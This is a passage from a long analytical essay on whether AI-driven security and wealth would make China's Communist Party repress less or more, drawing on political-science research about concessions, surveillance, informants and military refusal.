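AI would probably reduce *c* a great deal. A state once needed many informants, police and analysts to watch its population, which limited how many people it could watch. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a recent forum essay, argues that AI can remove this limit. Boix adds that better information lets a dictator target individual opponents, which costs less than indiscriminate repression and provokes less anger.

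Being secure also makes repression less risky for a ruler. One reason not to jail a popular blogger today is that his readers might do something about it. If they can't do anything, jailing him is as safe for the ruler as leaving him alone.

How far *c* falls depends on the kind of repression. Imprisoning people requires cells, food and guards, while deleting a post costs almost nothing, and AI could delete it before anyone reads it. The rule therefore suggests that a secure party might imprison fewer people but keep censoring.

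AI wealth would also raise *L*, because the party would have more to lose. In the last row, *L* is ten times as large as in the first, *c* is a tenth as large, and *q* is a hundredth as large. These changes cancel out, so the party has as much reason to repress the act as it does in the first row.

The remaining term, *m*, matters because the party restricts some things for reasons other than fear of overthrow. In 2021 the government limited people under 18 to about three hours of online games a week, and the broadcasting regulator told television stations to stop showing men it considered effeminate. For some acts, such as complaining, *m* could be negative if leaders wanted to hear the complaints. When the party has nothing to fear, its leaders' tastes matter more, and those may change when the leader does.

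### Fear also makes rulers give things away

The main objection to the security argument is that fear leads rulers to make concessions as well as to arrest people. If the party had nothing to fear, it would have less reason to jail people but also less reason to make concessions.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) give the best-known theory of such concessions in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* They try to explain why the elites of nineteenth-century Europe let poor people vote, when the poor would use their votes to tax them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) later gave them and Simon Johnson its economics prize for studying how institutions form.

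The two economists argue that elites gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution and could not otherwise make a believable promise of future payments. Poor people can seriously threaten a revolt only now and then. At such a moment the elite can offer them money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once they have gone home. The vote is much harder to take back, so granting it makes the promise believable.

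This example applies the model's equations to invented numbers. A poor woman has an income of 5 a year. The highest workable tax on the rich would raise her income to 7, which is what she would get every year if the poor could vote. After a revolution she would get 6 a year, because the fighting would destroy part of the economy. She values each year's income 90 percent as much as the previous year's.

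| Share of years in which revolt is possible | What the elite does | Her income |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5 |
| 20% | Gives the poor the vote at the first dangerous moment | 5 until then, 7 afterward |
| 60% | Pays the poor in dangerous years and keeps power | About 6.6 in dangerous years, 5 in others |

If revolt is possible in 20 percent of years, the best the elite can offer a poor citizen without extending the vote is worth only about 5.6 a year to her, so she would prefer revolution. If revolt is possible in 60 percent of years, she knows the elite will soon have to pay again, and payments alone can satisfy her. Payments become enough at about 44 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, got a welfare state without a wider franchise, while Britain and France extended the vote.

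A party that nobody could overthrow belongs in the first row. The woman gets no vote and no payments, but nobody has a reason to repress her either. The security argument could therefore be right about repression, and she could still be worse off than people whose rulers fear them.

The party has often dealt with unrest case by case, as when it paid strikers their back wages. This approach resembles the last row. Oddly, the model implies that if AI made dangerous moments rarer without ending them, people would have less reason to trust such payments, and a crisis might force the party to share power. However, the party might avoid this by using force, and the model doesn't give the elite any police.

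*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) presents a model in which revolt threatens the elite during recessions, when people have less to lose. In normal times the elite shares nothing. Lasting abundance might therefore keep people from revolting and, by removing that threat, end the elite's concessions.

This later paper's theory concerns governments that rich people run in their own interest, so it leaves out socialist dictatorships. China's party took power by expropriating the rich, so the theory fits it poorly. The theory would fit better if the party came to live on income from AI systems and had to defend that income against everyone else.

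The theory fits the land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to fear of communist revolt. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in a reform that began in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments also needed productive workers, so it is hard to tell how much of what they did for their people came from fear. A secure party with AI income would not fear revolt or need workers, so it would have neither of these reasons to help its people.

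### How often fear has brought democracy

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote, offers an unusually detailed test. Farm laborers rioted across the English countryside between the parliamentary elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, though at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 of the riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of 244 constituencies.

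Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further toward candidates who supported reform. By the study's most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of those candidates' gains. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, so the laborers probably had not simply rioted in places that already favored reform.

Fear seems to have been only one of the reasons Members of Parliament supported the reform. They passed an early version of it by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part in that vote, while violence in towns had some influence and violence in the countryside had none.

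One famous piece of evidence is also weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and von Knebel repeats the line. Osborne (2024) checked the original speech and argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Grey used "revolution" to mean sweeping electoral change, including universal suffrage, rather than an uprising.

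*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) poses a broader challenge. It examines every transition to democracy since 1800 and concludes that rulers deliberately chose to share power in at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that let it happen. This should not reassure Chinese citizens, because a party that nobody could overthrow would survive such mistakes.

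### What automation would do to the other reasons

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, partly because countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence, since unarmed crowds and strikes can also threaten a government. Von Knebel gives more weight to governments' need for mass armies and educated workers. Automation could remove those needs as well as the fear of revolt, so the disagreement matters less for China than it might seem.

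A 2021 essay on whether democracy will last uses Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to make a similar case. When most wealth was farmland, elites had a lot to fear from democracy because the poor could hope to seize the land and divide it up. Industry gave elites less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and its owners gain from educated workers. Industry also made refusing democracy more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities and states needed mass armies.

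The essay predicts that full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines could break up protests. People without jobs might also demand much larger payments from the state. A new government could redirect a data center's profits without interrupting its work, so whoever controlled those profits would have more to lose from democracy. In China, the party would control them, so automation would raise *L*.

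Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies, where politicians who ignore the people harmed by automation can lose the next election. He thinks such a correction is highly unlikely in authoritarian states, particularly if the rulers feel none of the harm.

The political system may also affect how far automation goes. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) presents a model in which democracies automate too little and governments run by the wealthy automate too much. Both tendencies grow as wealth becomes more concentrated. A party that wanted to stop depending on its workers would have a further reason to automate more than is efficient.

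### Free to speak, but without influence

If the party had had nothing to fear from the protests of November 2022, it might have let them go ahead while the police watched, jailed nobody, and left the videos online. It might also have kept the Covid controls for another year. China would have looked freer judging by the number of arrests, but people would have lost whatever influence their protests actually had.

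Speech could still affect policy if leaders wanted the information or found an argument convincing. In a 2010 remark that Boix quotes, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny said his government treated the internet as a kind of focus group and liked to do what people wanted, as long as this did not conflict with its own interests. A secure party might likewise clean up a river after complaints about the smell but ignore complaints about who gets the income from AI.

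The 2025 essay seems too pessimistic in doubting the value of speech that doesn't influence the government, because much of what people say is meant for one another. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness that looked like SARS, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. If he and others had been free to talk, more doctors could have protected themselves without any change in policy. Novels, religious services and honest history books also have value even if they never influence officials. But people would have these freedoms only while the party allowed them, and if a later leader took them away, nobody could force him to restore them.

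## Whether secure rulers have in fact repressed less

If safety makes rulers more tolerant, the safest rulers should repress least. Political scientists have often tested whether danger leads to repression, but much less often whether repression fades once the danger has gone. The second question is the one that matters for a party that nobody could overthrow.

### Threat and repression across countries

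Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) reviews about forty years of statistical research on repression, a term he uses for everything from surveillance and bans to mass killing. Every study of the question found that governments repress more when people protest, strike or rebel more. He calls this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness".

The security argument needs something like this law, because safety would not reduce repression that had nothing to do with danger. But the law doesn't specify how much repression remains when nobody challenges the government. Davenport also notes that researchers don't know exactly what rulers react to. The American Communist Party was mostly tame between the 1930s and the 1960s, yet the government pursued it hard. Davenport thinks governments react more strongly to people who want to replace the whole system, even if those people do little.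 So protection against riots might not reassure a ruler who finds ideas threatening.

*The Use of Repression as Response to Domestic Dissent* examines whether demonstrations, strikes, riots, guerrilla attacks and revolutions made an outbreak of state terror more likely in 149 countries from 1977 to 2002. Only guerrilla attacks did. The worst state violence therefore seems to be a response to armed threats, and a party whose machines could stop any armed group would have less reason to use it. We can infer little from this about censorship or the jailing of bloggers.

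Some of the studies Davenport reviewed found that full dictatorships repress less than governments that mix democratic and authoritarian features. This fits the argument that secure rulers repress less, if the rulers of the tightest dictatorships feel the most secure. Later work, including some by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, found instead that full dictatorships repress about as much as mixed governments, and that only the most democratic countries repress less.

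### Leaders with secure jobs

*Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (Ritter, 2014) tests this more directly, using records of events in all states from 1990 to 2004. It found that leaders whose jobs were more secure were less likely to start repressing, but repressed more severely when they did.

*Conflict Processes and Courts* (Ritter 2010), an earlier version of the work, explains why the two might go together. In its model, a ruler and an opposition group disagree over a policy, and the ruler can offer the group part of what it wants. If they don't settle, he chooses a level of repression *r*, the group chooses a level of dissent *d*, and he wins with probability *r* / (*r* + *d*). A ruler who wins stays in office with probability *p*, and one who loses everything stays with probability *p*/2.

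A defeated ruler loses 45 percentage points if *p* is 90 percent but only 10 if *p* is 20 percent. A more secure ruler therefore fights harder, and repression in the model rises in proportion to *p*. Both sides can foresee this harder fight, so they are also more willing to settle. In Ritter's simulation, both preferred a settlement in 150 of 1,024 cases when *p* was 20 percent and in 525 when it was 80 percent.

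She tested the model on 1,847 yearly observations from 133 countries. A commercial risk rating scored each government's stability from 0 to 12. Her equations imply roughly the following for a country that is average in other respects.

| | Least stable government | Most stable government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repression or dissent in a year | 72% | 48% |
| Severity of repression if there is conflict (highest score about 10) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
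| Chance × severity | 1.3 | 1.3 |

On these figures, stable governments repressed less often but not less overall. This counts against the security argument, but two features of the research limit how far it applies to a party with AI guards. First, the stability rating includes popular support, so some governments score well because people like them. Second, even the most secure ruler in the model loses half his chance of survival if he is defeated, whereas a party that would stay in power whatever happened would not have that reason to fight hard.

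### When fear works, there is little to count

Counts of protests and arrests may not distinguish a city where nobody minds the government from one where everybody hates it but is too frightened to march. There may be no protests or arrests in either city.

Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, used rainfall to try to address this problem. Rain keeps people from protesting but should not otherwise affect what the police do, so it helps separate the effect of protest on repression from the effect of repression on protest. They matched daily rainfall with protests and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and American states from 1974 to 1995.

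Protest led to more repression only where governments were unlikely to have already used preventive measures such as curfews, surveillance or early arrests. Where they probably had, protest had no measurable effect on later repression. Ritter and Conrad argue that this is because people who march despite such measures have already shown that they are hard to frighten. Some governments then repress them more harshly, while others give in.

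Governments also hide some of their repression. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a regime that faces organized activists and can make concessions, repress them openly or pay extra to repress them secretly. The public learns from open repression that there is a movement to join. If secrecy becomes cheaper, total repression rises but open repression falls, so the regime can look more tolerant while becoming harsher.

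They found signs of this in the records of Brazil's military dictatorship, where revealed and concealed repression tended to move in opposite directions. They also combined repression data with opinion surveys to estimate monthly levels of repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Visible repression rose, but their estimate of total repression was near its maximum throughout. Russia may have seemed milder earlier only because it hid more of its repression.

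These problems make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the party has relaxed. An activist convicted of running an illegal business will not appear in most counts of political prisoners. If AI let the police find and warn critics privately, arrests could fall without anyone becoming freer. People openly doing things the party used to punish would be better evidence of tolerance.

### Taiwan and South Korea

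Taiwan and South Korea offer such evidence, since their rulers legalized opposition and allowed free elections. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, they would have done this because they feared revolt. Slater and Wong (2012) argue instead that strong ruling parties sometimes give up dictatorship because they are confident, and call this "conceding to thrive". Unlike an army, a ruling party can allow democracy and stay in government by winning free elections.

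They give three conditions for it. The party must be much stronger than its rivals, usually because it has run a capable state and made the country richer. It must receive a clear warning that its power has peaked, such as a bad election result, an economic crisis, large protests or a loss of foreign support. And its leader must decide that reform is the surest way to stay in power.

Taiwan best fits the idea that secure rulers repress less. The Kuomintang, the nationalist party that had ruled the island under martial law since 1949, began to lose ground in limited elections in the early 1980s. President Chiang Ching-kuo let an opposition party form in 1986 and lifted martial law the next year. The Kuomintang won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and held the presidency until 2000.

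South Korea is more ambiguous. Its ruling party accepted direct presidential elections in June 1987, after weeks of protest that brought more than a million people onto the streets. According to Hanelt's (2023) review of *From Development to Democracy*, Slater and Wong think this was still a choice, because the rulers could have cracked down as they had before. In 1980 the army had killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. Accepting elections was risky, but the ruling party's candidate won with less than 37 percent of the vote because two opposition leaders split the opposition vote. But a government facing crowds of that size was surely also afraid, so the case supports both theories.

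*The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong, 2013) counts China among the countries well placed to follow. According to Hanelt, Slater and Wong's later book argues that the party refused democracy in 1989 because its economic record was still too weak for it to concede with confidence. Its record is much better now, but as they pointed out in 2012, without even partly competitive elections the party has trouble telling when its support is slipping or whether it would win a free vote. *Whither China?* (O'Brien, 2024) notes that Slater and Wong too call a democratic transition there unlikely, "even remote".

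O'Brien, who studies protest in China, says the party may not feel as strong as it looks. The local officials he has interviewed often seem to be "just trying to hang on", although many Western scholars think the party manages protest expertly. He also suggests that the best moment to concede may already have passed.

If the party no longer needed workers, the first condition of the mechanism might still hold, since a party with AI wealth could offer voters a great deal and might well win elections for a time. The second condition is much less likely to hold, because the warning works only if a party that ignores it risks losing everything. Malaysia's ruling party, which Slater and Wong think missed its best chance in 1998, lost power twenty years later. A party that no crowd or strike could remove would not face that risk, so it would have little to gain by holding elections early.

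Slater and Wong are also describing a party's confidence that it can win elections. The Kuomintang expected people to vote for it, partly because decades of growth had produced a large middle class that preferred moderate parties. The security argument is about a party's confidence that it can defeat any opposition, whatever people want. If AI took the middle class's jobs, the Communist Party could become more confident of defeating opposition but less confident of winning votes. Taiwan is therefore good evidence that a strong party can relax its control, but poor evidence that a party would do so if nobody could remove it.

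### Singapore

Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and the city-state's output is now about $90,000 a person, among the highest in the world. In the 2011 election the party had its worst result since independence, though it still won 60 percent of the vote and 81 of 87 seats. Slater and Wong thought this put it in the ideal position to concede democratic reforms and still thrive. It did not do so, and in May 2025 it won 87 of 97 seats under much the same rules.

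Singapore's ruling party has become less harsh in its use of detention without trial. In February 1963 the authorities detained more than 100 left-wing politicians, unionists and others without trial, some of them for many years. In 1987 they detained 22 people over an alleged Marxist conspiracy. Since then they have used detention without trial mainly against suspected terrorists and spies. As the security argument would predict, the government stopped detaining its opponents this way once they posed little danger.

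Public speech, however, remained restricted. Even one person needs a police permit to demonstrate outdoors, except in a corner of one park. In 2020 prosecutors charged an activist who had posed for a photograph near a police station with a smiley face drawn on cardboard. A 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. The government can maintain these controls with little effort, which may be why it kept them when it no longer needed mass detentions.

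Singapore's rulers could lose power in an election. They also need a skilled workforce, as the former rulers of South Korea and Taiwan did, while a party funded by AI income would not need one.

### China as it grew richer

China's GDP per person rose from about 9,500 yuan in 2002, when Hu Jintao became party leader, to about 40,000 in 2012, when Xi Jinping succeeded him, and about 100,000 in 2025. Some of the increase is inflation, but people still became several times richer, and no rival party appeared. If wealth and the lack of a challenger were enough to make the party repress less, repression should have eased over this period.

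The government later used less open violence than in 1989, when the army killed at least hundreds of people in Beijing. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes a long shift toward selective coercion, often before anyone has protested. Censors came to rely less on outright bans and more on delaying access to information or burying it under other material.

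During Hu's decade in power, newspapers investigated local abuses, lawyers took on political cases, and people argued about politics online. The government still repressed dissent. It blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and that December a court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for his part in a petition for democracy. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied deleted social media posts from 2011 and found that censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of the government. The censors mainly removed posts that might lead to collective action, whether those posts criticized the government or praised it. This supports the security argument's main assumption, that censors care more about danger than about insults.

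Xi narrowed these openings. In July 2015 the police began questioning or detaining about 300 rights lawyers and their associates. Mass detentions in Xinjiang began in 2017, and a national security law for Hong Kong ended most open opposition there in 2020. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 32 journalists in Chinese prisons in 2012 and 50 in 2024. Freedom House, an American research group, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, based only on what outside experts can see. It lowered China's score from 15 out of 100 in its 2017 report to 9 in its 2025 report.

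Spending on domestic security also rose, at about the same pace as the economy. The budget item that pays for police, courts and prisons grew from about 350 billion yuan in 2007 to 710 billion in 2012 and 1.44 trillion in 2022. That was about 1.3 percent of GDP in 2007 and 2012, and 1.2 percent in 2022. The state therefore tightened control under Xi without spending a larger share of GDP on security. Better technology may be one reason. But the budget item also covers ordinary crime, so it is a poor measure of political repression.

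This record refutes the idea that growth alone makes the party tolerant, but not the argument that secure rulers repress less, because the party's leaders did not act or talk as if they were secure. The police recorded 87,000 public disturbances in 2005, ten times as many as in 1993. Soon after taking office, Xi told officials privately that the Soviet party had collapsed because its members lost their convictions and nobody was man enough to resist. In 2013 the leadership circulated a secret memorandum, Document No. 9, that warned of threats such as constitutional democracy and an independent press.

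If every crackdown is taken as proof that leaders were afraid, the security argument is circular and no evidence could count against it. The protest figures and the leaders' private words are better evidence, because they do not depend on how much the party repressed. Even so, fear explains some cases poorly. Uyghur militants carried out several deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014, but most of the people the state later detained had nothing to do with them. Officials presented the camps as a way to change how people thought, which goes well beyond stopping attacks.

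The need for growth also gave the party a reason for restraint. According to Chatham House, the party kept firm political control but let scientists, students and business people travel and exchange ideas, because innovation depended on them. AI systems that did most of the research would weaken that reason.

### November 2022

On November 24, 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that Covid barriers had trapped the residents or slowed the firefighters, which officials denied. Over the next few days people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, often holding up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. Some protesters in Shanghai called for Xi and the party to step down.

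The party responded with both concessions and arrests. Police filled the streets where people had gathered and searched passersby's phones for foreign apps. On December 7 the government ended most compulsory testing and let people with mild infections stay at home. Over the next weeks the police quietly detained some of the protesters. Cao Zhixin, a young editor in Beijing, had recorded a video asking the public not to let her and her friends disappear. The authorities held her until April 2023. In January 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin, who had made a documentary about the protests, to three and a half years in prison.

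Ritter and Conrad's research helps explain this. China already used censorship and surveillance to prevent protest, and the protesters came out anyway, so it was unclear whether more force would work. The government announced its concession nationwide but kept many of the arrests quiet. Publicizing the arrests would have reminded people of the movement, much as in Titova and colleagues' model.

To the extent that the protests hastened the reopening, people gained something because the party felt threatened, and some were punished for the same reason. Chen's sentence fits the security argument poorly, because the court imposed it more than two years after the protests and the policy they opposed had ended. The party may have feared that the film would inspire others, or wanted to control how people remember the protests.

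### Did surveillance technology make the party relax?

China's police bought a great deal of AI during the 2010s, which allows a closer test. If better tools make officials feel safer, repression should ease in the places that have them.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020 and matched them by place with government purchases. In a database of nearly 3 million public contracts, they found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial recognition firms.

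Security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest in their area, with the largest rise in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. The results were similar when the study used local weather to check that unrest was the cause, since weather affects whether people gather but should have no other connection with AI contracts.

Beraja and colleagues then found that weather that usually encourages unrest produced less of it in places whose security agencies had already bought more AI. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the effect probably came from policing rather than from a place being rich or modern. Agencies that bought more AI went on to hire fewer police and shifted toward skilled desk jobs.

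The purchases are good evidence that officials turn to technology when they feel threatened. The fall in unrest shows that AI can make them safer, at least from protest. But the study did not measure whether they then arrested or censored fewer people. Fewer protests might mean that the police no longer needed to arrest anyone, or that people had become more afraid.

The political scientist Xu Xu's 2021 article *To Repress or to Co-opt?* comes closer to answering this question. Xu argues that a ruler who doesn't know which citizens are dangerous has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with public services. With digital surveillance, the ruler can identify the dangerous few, jail them, and spend less on everyone else.

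Chinese counties installed digital surveillance systems at different times, which let Xu test this by comparing how counties changed after installation with how other counties changed over the same period. Counties with the new systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. All three changes support the hardening argument, since better control brought more repression and less sharing.

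The result damages the security argument less than it appears to. Arrests might rise at first because the police can find people they had been looking for, then fall once most activists are in prison or have given up. Counties may also have installed the surveillance systems because they expected trouble, although the comparison reduces this problem if the two groups of counties had been changing in similar ways beforehand. Surveillance made officials better informed without making the party impossible to overthrow, and the ruler in Xu's model jails activists because he still fears an uprising.

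Both studies concern older technology. Facial recognition can find a known face in a crowd, but it cannot read a million private conversations and judge which matter, as language models can. Recent research has looked more at how surveillance systems operate than at how they affect repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that police use in Xinjiang. It lists combined government records and data that identify members of vulnerable groups among the features that make the systems useful for repression. A comparison of six cases cannot show whether governments repress less once such a system is running, and nobody has yet repeated Xu's test for China's newer AI.

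### Reasons to repress without fear

A party that felt safe could still repress for other reasons, such as doctrine. In 2021 China made insulting the country's heroes and martyrs a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. That year a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months for posts questioning the official account of a border clash with India. His posts resemble the criticism that censors had often left alone ten years earlier, because they did not call on people to organize.

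AI wealth might strengthen this motive. Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, points out that the party has long had to reconcile its socialist commitments with a partly capitalist economy. If machines produced plenty for everyone and computers could plan the economy, the party's leaders could claim that Marx had been right. They might then see less harm in debate, or less reason to tolerate people who still disagreed.

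The people who carry out repression have interests of their own. A county party chief may be sure that nobody will overthrow the party but still worry that a protest outside his office will keep him from being promoted. He has reason to suppress it even if Beijing would not mind. Police forces need threats to justify their budgets, and companies now depend on those budgets too. Within two years of a first security contract that followed local unrest, the firms in Beraja and colleagues' study produced about 49 percent more software and became three times as likely to start exporting. A local government that wants a thriving AI industry therefore has an economic reason to keep buying surveillance after unrest ends.

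Habit may be the hardest of these to change. Research consistently finds that protest leads to repression, but repression only sometimes reduces protest. Davenport and Loyle, in *The States Must Be Crazy*, ask why governments persist with a method whose results are uncertain. They use official records of how American authorities acted against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Davenport's earlier review suggests that governments persist because a policy with momentum is difficult to stop.

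*The Death and Life of State Repression*, a book based on periods of repression around the world from 1976 to 2006, describes repression as slow to change. It rarely eases unless something disturbs the ruling group. Democratization does the most to end it, while economic sanctions and public criticism from abroad do not seem to help. This weakens the argument that secure rulers repress less, because little could disturb a party that nobody can threaten. The slow pace of change also gives some reason to doubt that AI wealth would quickly make repression much worse.

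The party's largest relaxation since 1949 did follow such a disturbance. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years the new leaders had cleared most of the half million or more people whom the party had branded "rightists" in the late 1950s. Many of these leaders, including Deng Xiaoping, had suffered in Mao's purges. The party was no safer than before, but its new leaders wanted different things from Mao.

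## Replacing police, informants and officials, and the insiders who remain

China's party-state relies on its citizens for money, and on millions of them to watch, report on or arrest the others. Even if the party lived entirely on AI income, it would still need these people until machines could do their jobs. Replacing them would leave the party's leaders with much less to fear from the public, but it would not protect the leaders from one another.

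### Who does the watching

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in his 2024 book *The Sentinel State* that Chinese surveillance depends more on people than on cameras. He worked largely from yearbooks in which Chinese counties report their own achievements, sometimes with figures the party normally keeps secret.

China's professional police force is small for its population. The country has about 2 million uniformed police, and the police bureau for domestic security probably has about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time officers in a country of about 16 million people. At that ratio, China would need 8.4 million secret police officers.

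Informants make up much of the difference. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are informants of the most common kind. Most of them are unpaid, and the police recruit others not included in this estimate. There is roughly one such informant for each person on the authorities' two blacklists, which cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups and former soldiers.

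Close surveillance takes far more labor. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists this closely would take about 37 to 64 million people.

Cameras and phone tracking can't easily replace informants. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that a mask or hat makes a face hard to recognize, and aluminum foil stops a phone from giving away its owner's location. People can also whisper or turn up the television to avoid being overheard. An informant is much harder to avoid because he might be any colleague, taxi driver or shopkeeper. The party can recruit so many informants because it has cells in villages and workplaces and influences who gets a good job. Other dictators can't buy that organization along with Chinese cameras.

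Pei thinks the system works well only while few people need watching. If a slump doubled the share of potential troublemakers from 1 to 2 percent of the population, the increase might overwhelm the police and their helpers. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of domestic security, and a slump would leave them with less money just as they needed more informants.

### What machines do already

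Pei's own figures suggest that machines could take over much of this work. Only about 3 percent of what ordinary informants report concerns known political enemies. The rest describes what is going on in society, and a language model could extract much of that from complaints and social media posts.

The police's own spies do more specialized work. In Shaanxi province, about 40 percent of them monitored places such as railway stations and shopping malls, where cameras could do most of the watching. About 10 percent infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. A machine could read the messages of a small church whose members have known one another for years, but it can't attend their meetings in someone's home.

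Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects machines to take over most police work too. The systems he describes are at very different stages of development, and some of his most alarming examples are hypothetical.

| Stage | Weber's examples |
|---|---|
| In use | 700 million cameras; software that searches them for, say, a person in a green hoodie; drones; AI advice on where to send patrols; chatbots that answer questions about public services |
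| On trial | A Lenovo system in the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them; a humanoid police robot in Hangzhou |
| Conjecture | Robots that arrest dissidents; a self-driving car that locks its passenger in and takes her to the police; an AI system that punishes and indoctrinates protesters with almost no human involvement |

His evidence for the trials comes largely from Chinese news reports, one of them headlined "Another Success!", so we can't learn much from it about how well the systems work. People in the two cities still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions. Police robots, which the police describe as "digital assistants, not digital deciders", are allowed to point out suspicious behavior but not to arrest anyone.

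Weber agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. They disagree mainly about how long that will remain true. Pei's book came out before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves, and searching for clothing, such as a green hoodie, can already find some people who wear masks. But robots would need better bodies than today's humanoids have to force their way into an apartment and take someone away.

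Much enforcement does not require anyone to be physically present. Weber points out that an AI system could cancel a dissident's train tickets, or block her phone from paying for transport while still letting her buy food. This would confine her to her neighborhood without a team of five outside her door. The state could do the same to another 14 million people for little more than the cost of computing. The limit Pei describes, where covering another 1 percent of the population would overwhelm the system, might therefore disappear long before robots could make arrests.

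Officials would lose some of their importance too. The authorities have begun to combine data across provinces in two regions with 283 million people, about a fifth of the population. Weber expects leaders in Beijing to rely increasingly on such data instead of reports from local officials, who have reason to hide bad news.

This would deprive the party of a useful excuse. It has long tolerated complaints about local officials, which direct anger away from the central leadership. People who believe Beijing sees everything may ask why it doesn't act on their complaints.

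### Soldiers who say no

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that a despot might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik, 2012) quotes the remark at the start of its account of why armies enter politics. A ruler can force an army to obey only by using other armed people, who must also decide whether to obey.

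On May 18, 1989, during the protests in Beijing, superiors ordered General Xu Qinxian to lead the 38th Group Army into the capital with 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armored vehicles. Xu refused. According to a transcript of his trial in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he said the protests were a mass political movement that should be resolved mainly by political means. He asked how soldiers could carry out the order when good and bad people, troops and civilians, were mixed together. He also said that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

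But Xu also passed the order on by telephone, and the 38th Group Army entered Beijing without him. Its troops fired on crowds in the west of the city on the night of June 3. A military court sent Xu to prison.

Xu was not the only officer with doubts. Senior generals resisted for weeks before the killing began, John Culver writes in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. By 1992 the leadership had replaced six of the seven regional commanders. The generals' doubts slowed the crackdown and left the party unsure of its army, but they did not save the protesters.

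That uncertainty can restrain a ruler even if he never hears anyone refuse, because he may avoid giving an order he isn't sure people will obey. It may also be one reason the party built such a large system for preventing protest. Pei says its leaders never wanted to go through 1989 again.

Suppose an order passes through ten people who could each block it, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 60 percent. If machines do most of the work and only two people must agree, that chance rises to about 90 percent. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because a ruler can replace someone who refuses, as the party replaced Xu, but one refusal can also encourage others. Leaflets in Tiananmen Square called Xu a hero of democracy, and prosecutors later used them against him.

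Automation would also let the ruler choose more carefully who enforces his orders. An army of 15,000 has to include many ordinary young men, some with friends or sisters in the crowd. All 50 operators in a control room could be people whose loyalty the party had checked for years, and they would never have to stand in front of the people they were attacking. The party would gain much of this advantage before its machines could act alone.

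### Allies as well as crowds

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that every dictator faces two problems, controlling the people he excludes from power and sharing power with the allies who help him rule. Allies are usually the greater danger. According to Svolik's figures, cited in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military.

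Rulers who use soldiers against the public become vulnerable to the soldiers, but are more exposed to the public if they don't (The American Prospect, 2012). Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that when only the army can defeat a mass opposition, generals use that position to demand more independence. Dragu and Przeworski use a mathematical model in *Preventive Repression* to show how secret police who stop opponents from organizing can also gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

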